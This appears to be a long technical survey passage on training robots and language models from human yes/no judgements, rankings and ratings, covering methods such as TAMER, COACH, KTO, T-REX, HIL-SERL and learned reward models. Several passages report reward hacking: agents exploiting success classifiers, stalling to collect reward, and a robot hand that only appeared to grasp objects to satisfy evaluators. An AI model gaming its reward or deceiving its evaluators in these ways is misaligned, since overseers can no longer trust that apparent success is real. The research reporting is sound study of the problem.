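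The formula uses only the difference between the number of "rights" and "wrongs", so two "rights" with no "wrongs" count the same as twelve "rights" with ten "wrongs". But twelve "rights" with ten "wrongs" is good evidence that the evaluator is not correct 80% of the time. The formula also treats every answer as independent. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) points out that someone who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. If the second answer just repeats the first, it adds no information, and the probability should stay at 0.80.

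Policy shaping supplements a reward. The agent uses the game's points to estimate how likely each action is to be the best one, then multiplies that estimate by the probability derived from the evaluator's answers. Griffith and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored each method by its gain over learning without an evaluator, with 1 as the maximum. When the evaluator judged every action and never erred, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while converting the answers into extra reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the evaluator was 80% accurate and answered half the time, policy shaping still scored higher in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05) but lower in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17).

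Griffith and colleagues also gave the algorithm wrong values of C when the teacher's true accuracy was 80%. Setting C to 55% made the comments almost useless. Setting it to 100% sped up learning in both games, but the researchers warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when comments are rare.

Cederborg and colleagues repeated the test with 26 volunteers, who judged recorded Pac-Man moves, and set C to 0.7. Agents that learned with the volunteers' answers averaged 462 points on one board, compared with 444 with a simulated teacher and 426 with no teacher. On a second board the averages were 413, 372 and 354. The simulated teacher knew one winning strategy and marked every departure from it as wrong, while the volunteers accepted other ways to win. The assumption that each state has one right action can therefore make an error-free teacher less useful than a person.

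The volunteers gave no answer about 30% of the time. Counting silence as approval improved learning. This may not hold elsewhere, because the recorded play was better than random and labelling every move "good" worked better than labelling every move "bad". When the researchers told evaluators that silence would count as approval, the average scores fell to 447 and 371.

### Better than the agent's usual behaviour

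TAMER and policy shaping both assume that the evaluator's opinion of an action does not depend on how the agent normally behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed them an example. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path.

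Each worker then trained the dog for three rounds. Its moves were scripted, so the training had no effect on them. In the first two rounds the dog behaved as described, and in the third every dog took the detour. After each move, the worker set a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats). For the first step of the third round, which was identical for everyone, the average feedback was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The workers used a slider, not yes/no buttons, but the sign of the average feedback changed, so forced yes/no answers would probably have changed too.

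MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles the advantage of an action under the agent's current policy π:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows that policy from state s onward. The optimal advantage discussed above can never be positive because it compares an action with the best available one, but an action can have a positive advantage over the current policy.

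Suppose the arm can hold the cup by the rim, the handle or the body. If it grips the rim, it loses the cup, which is worth 0. If it grips the handle, it fumbles and recovers, which is worth 6. If it grips the body, it succeeds cleanly, which is worth 10. While the arm nearly always grips the rim, gripping the handle has an advantage of about 6 and gets a "yes". Once the arm nearly always grips the body, gripping the handle has an advantage of about −4 and gets a "no". Gripping the body then has an advantage close to 0, which would explain why people stop praising an agent that has learned its task.

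The researchers' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the feedback f directly into the policy update:

change in the policy's parameters = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here α is the step size, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of parameter change that makes action a more likely. A "yes" makes the action more likely, a "no" makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing.

Suppose an evaluator says "yes" to the handle grip five times early in training and "no" five times later. In policy shaping, the answers cancel, and the probability that the grip is optimal returns to 0.5. In TAMER, the prediction shifts gradually from approval towards disapproval, so for a while the agent acts on an out-of-date average. COACH uses each answer when it arrives, so the early answers move the arm away from the rim and the later ones away from the handle.

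A trainer used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simplest but tended to forget them. In one demonstration, the trainer taught the TAMER robot to stay still near a ball by giving many quick rewards, which the program added together. Later the robot correctly stayed still, received a single reward, and then drove forward. That reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so the predicted reward for staying still fell below the one for moving. Under COACH, any positive feedback makes the robot more likely to repeat the action. The only trainer had helped to design COACH, so the comparison illustrates this failure but does not show how common it is.

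*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if the feedback equals the advantage, but a yes/no answer gives only the advantage's sign. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) uses feedback of −1, 0 or 1, which only indicates the direction of the update. According to *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), updates scaled by the policy's gradient become weak when the policy gives an action a probability near 1, which makes established bad behaviour hard to correct.

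### A label for a success classifier

Many evaluators answer only once, after watching a whole attempt. A success classifier learns from these answers by giving each attempt x a score s(x) and turning it into a probability:

P(yes) = σ(s(x))

loss = −log P(yes) if the answer was "yes", and −log(1 − P(yes)) if it was "no"

An attempt with a score of 2 has an 88% chance of a "yes". A "yes" adds 0.13 to the loss and a "no" adds 2.13. If three evaluators in five say "yes" to attempts of a certain kind, a classifier trained on every answer learns a probability of about 0.6. Training on the majority verdict pushes that probability towards 1, so the classifier's output no longer shows that evaluators disagreed.

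In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) trained Flamingo, a model that answers questions about images and video, on questions such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?". Human raters had marked when each attempt first succeeded, and the researchers used the majority verdict. They cut the recordings into clips of about seven seconds and labelled a clip "yes" if it ended in a successful state. For a simulated household, about 547,000 recordings gave 1.4 million labelled clips. Putting the task into the question lets one classifier cover many tasks, and the researchers found that this classifier could outperform purpose-built ones when the wording or the camera view was new.

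The rule for combining the clips determines what counts as success. For the robot tasks, Du and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the first clip showed failure and the last showed success. In the household, they counted an attempt as successful if any clip showed success. The household rule, like RoboArena's definition of success, can therefore count an attempt as successful even if the robot later undid its success.

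An agent that learns from a success classifier's output can exploit the classifier, like any other reward model, by finding situations that the classifier overrates. Stanford's lecture slides *Learning Rewards* recommend adding the states that the agent visits to the classifier's negative examples as training continues. If the agent finds a strange position for the cup that scores well, that position soon becomes a negative example. Some of the added states will be real successes, wrongly labelled as failures. But if each training batch contains equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the classifier should still give real successes a probability of at least about 0.5.

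The timing of the reward also matters. Suppose each attempt ends as soon as the cup is in the rack, and the arm receives the classifier's probability as a reward every second. Holding the cup near the rack for 30 seconds at a probability of 0.2 gives a total reward of 6, while finishing at once gives about 1. Giving the reward only at the end of the attempt removes the incentive to delay, but leaves the arm without guidance along the way. Several of the robots trained on human success labels have learned from rewards given only at the end.

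### Desirable and undesirable answers from a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every answer it could give, so developers can train it on judgements without a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does this with comparisons, while *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses single answers marked "desirable" or "undesirable". KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

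The method starts from the change in the model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x:

r(x, y) = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a copy saved before this stage of training. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the answers the current model would give. In the form given in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), the loss for one answer is

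λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀))) if the answer is desirable

λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))) if the answer is undesirable

Training therefore raises r above the reference point for desirable answers and lowers it below that point for undesirable ones. β sets how sharply the loss changes around the reference point, and developers can adjust the weights λ_D and λ_U to compensate when one label is much more common. With β and both weights set to 1, an answer one point above the reference has a loss of 0.27 if it is desirable and 0.73 if it is undesirable.

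KTO's loss is steepest at the reference point and almost flat far from it. A desirable answer five points below the reference has a loss close to the maximum but barely changes the model, whereas in Bradley-Terry training the least expected judgements change the scores most. KTO is therefore less sensitive to wrong labels, but it also learns little from a good answer that has become very unlikely under the model.

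Ethayarajh and colleagues split each comparison into two labels, "desirable" for the preferred answer and "undesirable" for the other. Models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters trained on these labels with KTO matched or exceeded models trained with DPO on the original pairs. KTO also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. Labels made this way are not quite real yes/no judgements, because the better of two poor answers still counts as desirable, but the researchers report that KTO's success does not depend on taking labels from comparisons. They also conclude that no single loss is best in every setting.

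### Questions about conduct

An evaluator can also answer yes/no questions about how a robot should behave. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012), 18 people taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour soda. The robot then asked scripted questions. For cereal, it performed a whole motion and asked "Can I pour cereal like this?" For soda, it asked about one feature of the motion, such as "Can I pour at different heights?" For salt, it moved its hand to a new starting position and asked for another demonstration.

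People took 3.3 seconds on average to answer the question about a whole motion and 24 seconds to give a demonstration. Questions about a feature took 7.2 seconds, or 4.1 without the few cases where the experimenter had to repeat the question. Thirteen of the 18 participants thought the questions about features were the smartest. People also seem to prefer such questions when they are the learners. In a separate experiment, 12 people learning simple tasks each asked roughly 40 questions, of which 82% concerned features and 81% were yes/no questions.

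A "yes" to a whole motion gives the robot another example to copy, possibly one that people would not have demonstrated because the arm is awkward to move that way. A "no" is harder to use because it applies to the whole motion, even if the robot's only mistake was tipping the box too early. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest asking after each part of the motion instead. Asking about a single feature also avoids the problem, but a plain "yes" or "no" may leave out a condition. One participant explained afterwards that they had said "yes, but that would only work for a full box of cereal". The robot did not learn from the answers, so the experiment measured how easy the questions were and not how much they would improve its pouring.

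A "no" can mean that the attempt failed or only that the evaluator would have preferred something else. In *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (2024), Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues separate these meanings into hard and soft constraints. Every acceptable plan must meet the hard constraints, such as setting the table. Soft constraints, such as leaving the cupboards closed, are preferences the user will give up if necessary. The planner looks for the plan that meets every hard constraint and has the lowest total penalty for breaking soft ones.

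The robot in this study used ten choices between pairs of simulated attempts, rather than yes/no answers about its conduct, to infer three preferences at once: how to leave the cupboards and fridge, how many of them to open, and in what order to do the tasks. A single choice can be ambiguous because the preferred attempt may be better in two respects. With error-free simulated users, the best model identified all three preferences 72% of the time. With a typical amount of noise in the choices, the best result was 22%. Asking "Do you mind if I leave the cupboard open?" would settle one preference directly, but only if the designer had thought to include that question.

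Developers of language models have also asked raters about explicit rules. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot built at DeepMind. Its developers gave people one rule at a time, asked them to try to make the chatbot break it, and then asked whether it had. A classifier trained on these judgements estimated the chance that a new reply broke a rule, and reinforcement learning combined this estimate with the score from a reward model trained on comparisons. When a rater says that a reply broke a named rule, developers learn what was wrong with it, which they don't learn when a reply loses a comparison.

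### From a checklist to a score

To train on several yes/no answers at once, an algorithm usually needs to combine them into one number. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

score = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Each y is 1 if the attempt meets the condition and 0 if not, and each w is that condition's weight. The table applies three weights to the five attempts at racking the cup.

| Condition (weight) | Clean success | Drop and retry | Toppled plate | Lift and drop | Never reaches cup |
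|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in the rack (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing dropped (1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing knocked over (2) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Score | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The attempt that never reaches the cup scores higher than the one that lifts the cup and drops it, because an arm that does nothing breaks no rules. Adding "the cup left the counter" as a criterion with a weight of 2 would reverse their order. A designer could instead count good conduct only when the attempt succeeds, which treats success as a hard constraint and gives both failed attempts a score of 0.

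Designers can choose the weights themselves, as RoboGrade's authors did, or fit them to comparisons. If the Bradley-Terry model uses the weighted sum as its score, then

P(A beats B) = σ(w₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ))

where a and b are the answers for the two attempts. The clean success and the toppled plate differ in only one condition, so if evaluators prefer the clean success 88% of the time, the weight of "nothing knocked over" is about 2. Fitted weights have the advantage of reflecting what evaluators actually choose.

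Overlapping questions can distort a score when designers choose the weights. If a checklist asks both "Did the robot drop the cup?" and "Did it need a second grasp?", a robot that drops the cup and retries loses points twice for one mistake. A wrong answer also shifts the score in proportion to the question's weight. If the evaluator misses the falling plate in the example, the run with the toppled plate scores 6 instead of 4, the same as the clean success.

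### How much information the answers can carry

In information theory, a yes/no answer carries one bit of information when both replies are equally likely beforehand. Five attempts can be ranked in 120 orders without ties, so a full ranking carries at most log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits. Five yes/no answers have 32 possible combinations and carry at most 5 bits.

Yes/no answers carry less when one reply is much more common. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an answer carries on average

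H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When one attempt in ten succeeds, each yes/no answer carries 0.47 bits of information on average, so five answers carry about 2.3 bits. In 59% of such sets all five attempts fail, and the answers then give no reason to favour one attempt over another. A ranking could still place an attempt that lifts the cup and drops it above one that never reaches the cup.

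| Answers about five attempts | Most information (bits) |
|---|---|
| One comparison of two attempts | 1 |
| Full ranking | 6.9 |
| "Did it succeed?" for each, half succeed | 5 |
| "Did it succeed?" for each, one in ten succeeds | 2.3 |
| Rating from 0 to 5 for each | 12.9 |
| Three-question checklist for each | 15 |

These figures are upper limits that assume evaluators never make mistakes. The checklist reaches 15 bits only if all 15 answers are unrelated and "yes" and "no" are equally likely for each, which is unlikely when a robot that drops the cup also tends to fail. Mistakes reduce the limits sharply. When "yes" and "no" are equally likely, an answer that is correct 80% of the time carries 0.28 bits and one that is correct 60% of the time carries 0.03, so it takes about ten answers at 60% accuracy to match one at 80%. Bits measure how much an answer narrows the possibilities, not whether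 the distinction is useful for training.

### A fixed standard

Rankings and yes/no answers carry partly different information. If every success ranks above every failure, a ranking of five attempts shows everything about which ones succeeded except where the line between successes and failures falls. The line can fall in six places, from above the best attempt to below the worst. An evaluator who has already ranked the attempts can find it with two or three yes/no answers, starting with the middle attempt. Together, the ranking and the line carry up to 9.5 bits.

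Further rankings could not locate that line, because they leave the scores without a zero point. A yes/no answer works like a comparison between the attempt and a fixed bar, t:

P(yes) = σ(r(A) − t)

With the bar in place, adding 100 to every attempt's score would change the predicted answers from "no" to "yes". A success classifier sets the bar at zero, so a positive score means "yes" is more likely than "no". The arm can use the score to decide whether to try again or stop, and a developer can tell whether the best of five attempts was any good.

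Combining rankings with yes/no answers requires care, because the rankings may depend on more than success. An evaluator might rank a harmless failure above a success that broke a plate, and then no cutoff in the ranking separates successes from failures.

The bar also varies with how evaluators understand the question. They apply nearly the same bar to "Is the cup in the rack?", but each must choose a bar for "Was that good?" The people who trained the virtual dog chose theirs according to how the dog had behaved before.

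## What has been trained from human judgements

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers showed that agents could learn difficult tasks from a few dozen to a few thousand human judgements. Researchers have since used such judgements to train robots to assemble electronics, fold laundry and make espresso. They also now train general-purpose reward models to judge robots in place of people, often using labels that no person provided.

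### Comparisons of short clips

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors to compare pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. The contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then usually took three to five seconds per comparison. The agents never received the task's real reward, but the researchers knew it and could use it to measure how well each agent had learned.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons per task did nearly as well as those trained on the real reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari video games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In Q*bert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. In the racing game Enduro the agent did better than one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the real score. An agent that moves at random rarely overtakes another car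 and so rarely scores, but the contractors favoured any progress towards overtaking.

The researchers also trained agents on answers from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher real reward. On the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. Human answers worked better on one task, which used a four-legged walker, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot standing upright. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

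In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours, and that a reward function that took two hours to write by hand produced a less elegant flip. The researchers made the backflip comparisons themselves. The evidence is a video, because there was no real reward to measure the result against.

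The clips in those 900 comparisons total at most an hour of footage, about 1% of the robot's practice. Christiano and colleagues estimate that learning a reward model cut the human interaction needed across their experiments by a factor of roughly 1,000.

The timing of the comparisons mattered too. When the researchers collected them all at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had trained on few clips of skilled play.

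### Learning to outperform the ranked attempts

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) used rankings to train agents that can do better than the demonstrations they learn from. Suppose three recordings show a robot moving one, two and three metres before it falls, ranked in that order. A reward model that fits this ranking may assign higher reward to moving further, and reinforcement learning can then look for a way to travel ten metres.

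Their method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), needed only 12 ranked recordings for each Atari game. The recordings came from game-playing programs at different stages of training. Twelve recordings give 66 pairs, which is very little data for a neural network, so for most games the researchers cut the recordings into 6,000 pairs of shorter clips. Each clip inherited the rank of its recording, so some labels were bound to be wrong, because a good game can contain a bad moment. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry loss on partial returns.

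In the main experiments, the researchers ranked the recordings by their real scores. In another test, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched the recordings in pairs and chose the better performance. The researchers collected six answers per pair, used the most common one, and dropped pairs that ended in a tie or in "not sure". That left 54 to 59 pairs per game. The table gives the score of the best recording and of the agents trained on each ranking. The agents' scores come from the best of three training runs.

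| Game | Best recording | Agent trained on true ranking | Human answers that were correct | Agent trained on human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
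| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

Agents trained with true rankings beat the best recording in seven of the eight games, and those trained with human answers did so in five. The method also worked on two of three simulated robots. One agent, trained on the nine worst recordings of a running robot, covered 46.9 units of distance, while the best of those nine recordings covered 12.5. But for a four-legged robot, the agent trained on the better set of recordings covered only 7.3 units, while the best recording covered 54.6.

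An agent can score highly even when its reward model is inaccurate. In Q*bert, the reward model's predictions matched the real scores poorly for play better than the recordings. The agent trained on the true ranking got its high score by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that none of the recordings contained.

### Asking about suspected successes

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) used yes/no answers to train a real robot arm to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book into a gap on a shelf. For each task, a person supplied 80 photographs of successful outcomes. During training, the system occasionally showed the person a camera image and asked whether it counted as success.

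The questions were meant to stop the arm from exploiting its success classifier. At regular intervals, the system looked through the states the arm had visited since the last question and picked the one the classifier rated most likely to be a success.

Singh and colleagues found that the common approach of asking about the most uncertain cases worked poorly, because the classifier needs to avoid false successes rather than be accurate everywhere, and false successes can only occur among the states it rates highly. If the person answers "no" about one of those states, it becomes a failure example and its score falls, so the arm is no longer rewarded for returning to it. A "yes" gives the classifier another example of success.

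The researchers combined this method, RAQ (reinforcement learning with active queries), with an earlier one, VICE (variational inverse control with events). VICE treats every state the arm visits as an example of failure, even the successful ones.

In the combined method, VICE-RAQ, a "no" changes nothing because the state already counts as a failure. The automatic failure examples therefore provide most of the protection against exploitation of the classifier. A "yes" adds the state to the success examples, which helps the classifier keep rewarding real successes, including ones that look unlike the original 80 photographs.

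The table shows success rates over ten trials after training.

| Task | Questions | VICE-RAQ | RAQ alone | VICE alone | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug onto coaster | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloth over box | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Book onto shelf | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The questions covered 0.2% to 0.4% of the steps in each run, and training took 90 minutes to four hours. Because the four methods started from similar information, the comparison isolates the value of the answers better than most robot studies do. On the mug task, 25 answers raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. On the cloth task, automatic failure examples were enough, and the 50 answers made no measurable difference.

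### From a success label to a policy update

In more recent systems, people still supply success labels, but at different points in the process. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, which collects its labels before the robot's training starts. An operator steers the robot for about five minutes to produce roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier trained on these examples then labels every attempt the robot makes as a success or a failure.

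The classifier is usually more than 95% accurate on test images, but that may still be too low. A ten-second attempt contains roughly 120 images, so a 5% error rate would mean about six mistakes per attempt. Where needed, the researchers collect extra examples that the classifier wrongly labels as successes or failures.

If the robot were racking a cup, the label would reach the policy as follows.

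1. The camera shows the cup in the rack. The classifier says "success", and the robot receives a reward of 1. Every earlier step received 0.
2. A second network estimates Q(s, a), the expected future reward. Training moves each estimate towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a number slightly below 1. The estimate for the final action moves towards 1, the one before it towards γ, and so on back through the attempt.
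3. Training changes the policy to favour actions with higher estimates.

If γ is 0.98, an action taken 10 steps before success has a value of about 0.82, and one taken 50 steps before has a value of about 0.36. Faster routes to success therefore receive higher values, although nobody has judged the robot's speed.

Luo and colleagues tested HIL-SERL on tasks such as inserting computer memory, fitting a timing belt and flipping an object in a pan. The robots succeeded in 100% of trials after one to two and a half hours of training for most tasks and six hours for the timing belt. Policies trained to imitate a similar amount of human data succeeded in 2% to 95% of trials, depending on the task, and took 1.8 times as long on average to complete the tasks.

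The success labels alone don't explain the results. The robots also learned from 20 to 30 demonstrations per task, and on most tasks an operator took over when an attempt was going badly. The researchers call these corrections crucial.

RECAP, a method from the company Physical Intelligence, puts the label at the end of each attempt. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, used it to improve a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The label determines the reward at each step:

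- 0 at the last step if the attempt succeeded
- a large negative number at the last step if it failed
- −1 at every other step

A value network learns from these rewards to predict how many steps remain until success, and gives a very low value when it expects failure. The algorithm then goes back through the recordings and calculates an advantage for each action:

advantage = rewards over the next few steps + value afterwards − value now

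In the attempt where the arm drops the cup and retries, the value network predicts success in 5 seconds just before the drop, a value of −5 (counting time in seconds for simplicity). One second later the cup is on the counter, and the network predicts success in 9 more seconds, a value of −9. The advantage of that second is −1 + (−9) − (−5) = −5. The arm then takes two seconds to pick up the cup again, which returns the value to −5. The advantage of the recovery is −2 + (−5) − (−9) = 2.

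The algorithm compares each action's advantage with a threshold for the task and labels the action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, given these labels. When the robot is deployed, its input includes "Advantage: positive", and it produces the kind of action that had that label. An operator can also take over during an attempt, and the algorithm labels all such corrections as positive.

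A single yes/no label for a whole attempt can therefore teach the robot to avoid dropping the cup and to recover when it does, provided the value network has learned from other attempts that dropping the cup causes a delay. Unless the definition of success rules out toppling a plate, the label can't teach the robot to avoid it, because the attempt takes no longer and still counts as a success. For espresso, the company's definition did exclude critical mistakes such as spilling the coffee.

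Using RECAP to train on the robot's own attempts more than doubled successful completions per hour on the espresso and varied laundry tasks, and roughly halved the failure rate. In one demonstration, the robot made espresso for 13 hours. As with HIL-SERL, the gains come from both labels and corrections.

### Ratings used as rankings

R4 (Ranked Return Regression for Reinforcement Learning) learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*) designed it to improve on an earlier method that assigned each rating a fixed band of scores. That method's loss pulled the scores of all attempts with the same rating towards the middle of the band, even if some "good" attempts were much better than others.

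R4 takes one attempt from each rating class, adds up the reward model's predicted rewards over each attempt, and ranks the totals. The loss is the average squared difference between these ranks and the human ratings. For example, an evaluator might rate the clean success 2, the toppled plate 1 and the attempt that never reaches the cup 0. If the reward model gives the toppled plate the highest total and the clean success the second highest, the loss is ((1 − 2)² + (2 − 1)² + (0 − 0)²) / 3 ≈ 0.67.

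Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, which gives the algorithm no indication of how to adjust the reward model. R4 uses "soft" ranks that change gradually as the totals change.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if ratings contain no errors, R4's loss is lowest for exactly those reward functions that give every higher-rated attempt a higher total reward. R4 therefore uses only the order of the ratings and discards the information that an attempt was bad in itself. If every attempt so far is rated "bad", there is no order to learn from. The researchers reduce this problem by splitting poor attempts into finer classes early in training and merging the classes later.

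On standard simulated robots with simulated ratings, R4 matched or outperformed earlier methods based on ratings and on comparisons. In a study where people rated attempts at two robot tasks, R4 outperformed the earlier rating method, although results varied a lot between participants. Participants reported that rating took little mental effort. The human study compared two ways of learning from ratings, so it doesn't show whether the same people would have taught the robots better with comparisons.

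### Good policies and accurate judgements

A successful training run shows that the judgements, together with everything else in the system, contained enough information for the task, not that they were accurate. In the T-REX experiment, 63% of the human answers about Beam Rider were correct, and the agent more than doubled the best score in the recordings. For Pong, 80% were correct, but the agent did worse than the best recording. An agent can also fail when the judgements are perfect, as the one trained on the true ranking for Hero did.

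The kind of mistake evaluators make may matter more than the number. Brown and colleagues randomly swapped adjacent attempts in a ranking of a simulated hopping robot's performance, and found that learning still worked well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. These swaps mostly misorder attempts of similar quality and favour no particular behaviour, unlike the mistakes of evaluators who consistently overlook toppled plates.

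Whether a test can detect such a mistake depends on how the researchers measure success. Christiano and colleagues and Brown and colleagues used real scores that did not depend on the evaluators. For espresso and laundry, the final success rates come from human annotations. If the annotators miss the same mistake as the people who labelled the training attempts, the policy will look successful. OpenAI's robot hand satisfied its evaluators in this way when it only appeared to grasp objects.

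### Reward models that stand in for people

Judging every attempt by hand is slow, and a classifier built for one task is no use for the next. Several groups have therefore trained general-purpose reward models that score a video against a written instruction. Wan and colleagues note that human verdicts are commonly used to train such cheaper judges. How much accuracy these judges lose depends on how far the new behaviour differs from the behaviour they were trained on.

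Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, first examined whether such a model should predict success or progress. They trained versions of the same vision-language model, which processes images and text, to predict one or the other on three simulated tasks, using correct labels from the simulator. Robots trained on predicted progress learned almost as fast as robots trained on the true success signal, while those trained on predicted success learned much more slowly.

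A yes/no reward was not too coarse for these robots, since the true success signal worked well. The difficulty came from using a model to predict it. One plausible reason is that confusing a near miss with a success changes a yes/no reward from 0 to 1 but moves a five-point score by only one point. In a further test with the five-point score, more accurate reward models produced more successful robots, with a correlation of 0.83.

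Lee and colleagues then built a dataset of real recordings with scores from 1 to 5. Most public recordings show successes, so they constructed failures from them in two ways. They either kept the video and changed the instruction, so that a robot putting a cup in a rack became a failed attempt to put it in the sink, or cut a successful video short to show partial progress. This produced 54,135 examples. People checked the test set of 2,831 recordings, but a program generated the training labels.

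On a real robot, policies trained with the resulting reward model did better than those trained with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for reasoning about physical tasks, but worse than those trained on rewards from people.

*Robometer* combines progress labels with comparisons. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. They assumed that progress rises evenly from 0 to 1 during each successful demonstration. This makes labelling easy, but the labels are sometimes wrong. If an operator drops a cup halfway through a demonstration, the cup lying on the counter gets a higher progress label than the cup in the gripper a moment earlier.

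Even progress makes no sense for a failed attempt, so the researchers used failures in comparisons. They constructed pairs in three ways:

- a successful or more advanced attempt beats a failed or less advanced one at the same task
- an attempt at the stated instruction beats an attempt at a different one
- a normal video beats a version in which part of the action runs backwards

None of these comparisons required new human judgements. People's judgements entered indirectly, through decisions about which recordings counted as successful demonstrations and through existing scores such as those from RoboArena. The model's preferences therefore mostly reflect rules the researchers chose about task completion. No rule ranks the clean success above the toppled plate, so the two are distinguished only if their existing scores differ.

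Robometer was 32% better than the best alternatives at telling successful attempts from poor ones. When the researchers used it to train robots or select training data, success rates were 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative in each category. As with human judgements, the scores were useful for those tasks, but most of the gain could have come from recognising when a task was complete.

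### Over-rewarding by learned judges

RoboArena offers a way to compare learned judges with people. Atreya and colleagues collected it to rank seven robot policies, using more than 600 paired trials in which the evaluators did not know which policy they were watching. In 2026, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, reused its recordings and scores to test three leading reward models:

- ReWind, trained on successful demonstrations and on altered versions of them that imitate failure
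- GVL, which asks a general vision-language model to estimate progress, in this case OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025
- Dopamine, a vision-language model trained further to predict progress

The researchers took each pair of attempts that an evaluator had scored differently and checked whether the reward model also ranked the higher-scored attempt first. Guessing would be right half the time. The three models were right 72% to 77% of the time on picking up and placing objects. Accuracy fell to roughly 60–65% for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools.

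These figures measure wrong orderings, which could come from underrating good attempts as well as overrating bad ones. The direct evidence of over-rewarding comes from individual recordings. In one, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl, but the lid hit the bowl and all three models still gave high rewards. In another, a robot poured some of the nuts outside the plate while the scores from two of the models kept rising. Tian and colleagues argue that the models have learned to recognise signs of progress that usually accompany success, but have seen few real examples of what people reject.

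Cameras may be part of the problem, because they don't record force or touch. Tian and colleagues reply that people can judge these behaviours without such measurements. This reply is only partly convincing for RoboArena, because its evaluators ran the trials themselves and may have seen or heard things the cameras missed.

To remedy this, they propose collecting and publishing far more recordings of failed, clumsy and unsafe behaviour, with human judgements attached. They tested the idea without retraining GVL's underlying model, by adding examples of failure to its prompt. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, but did not help with tool use.

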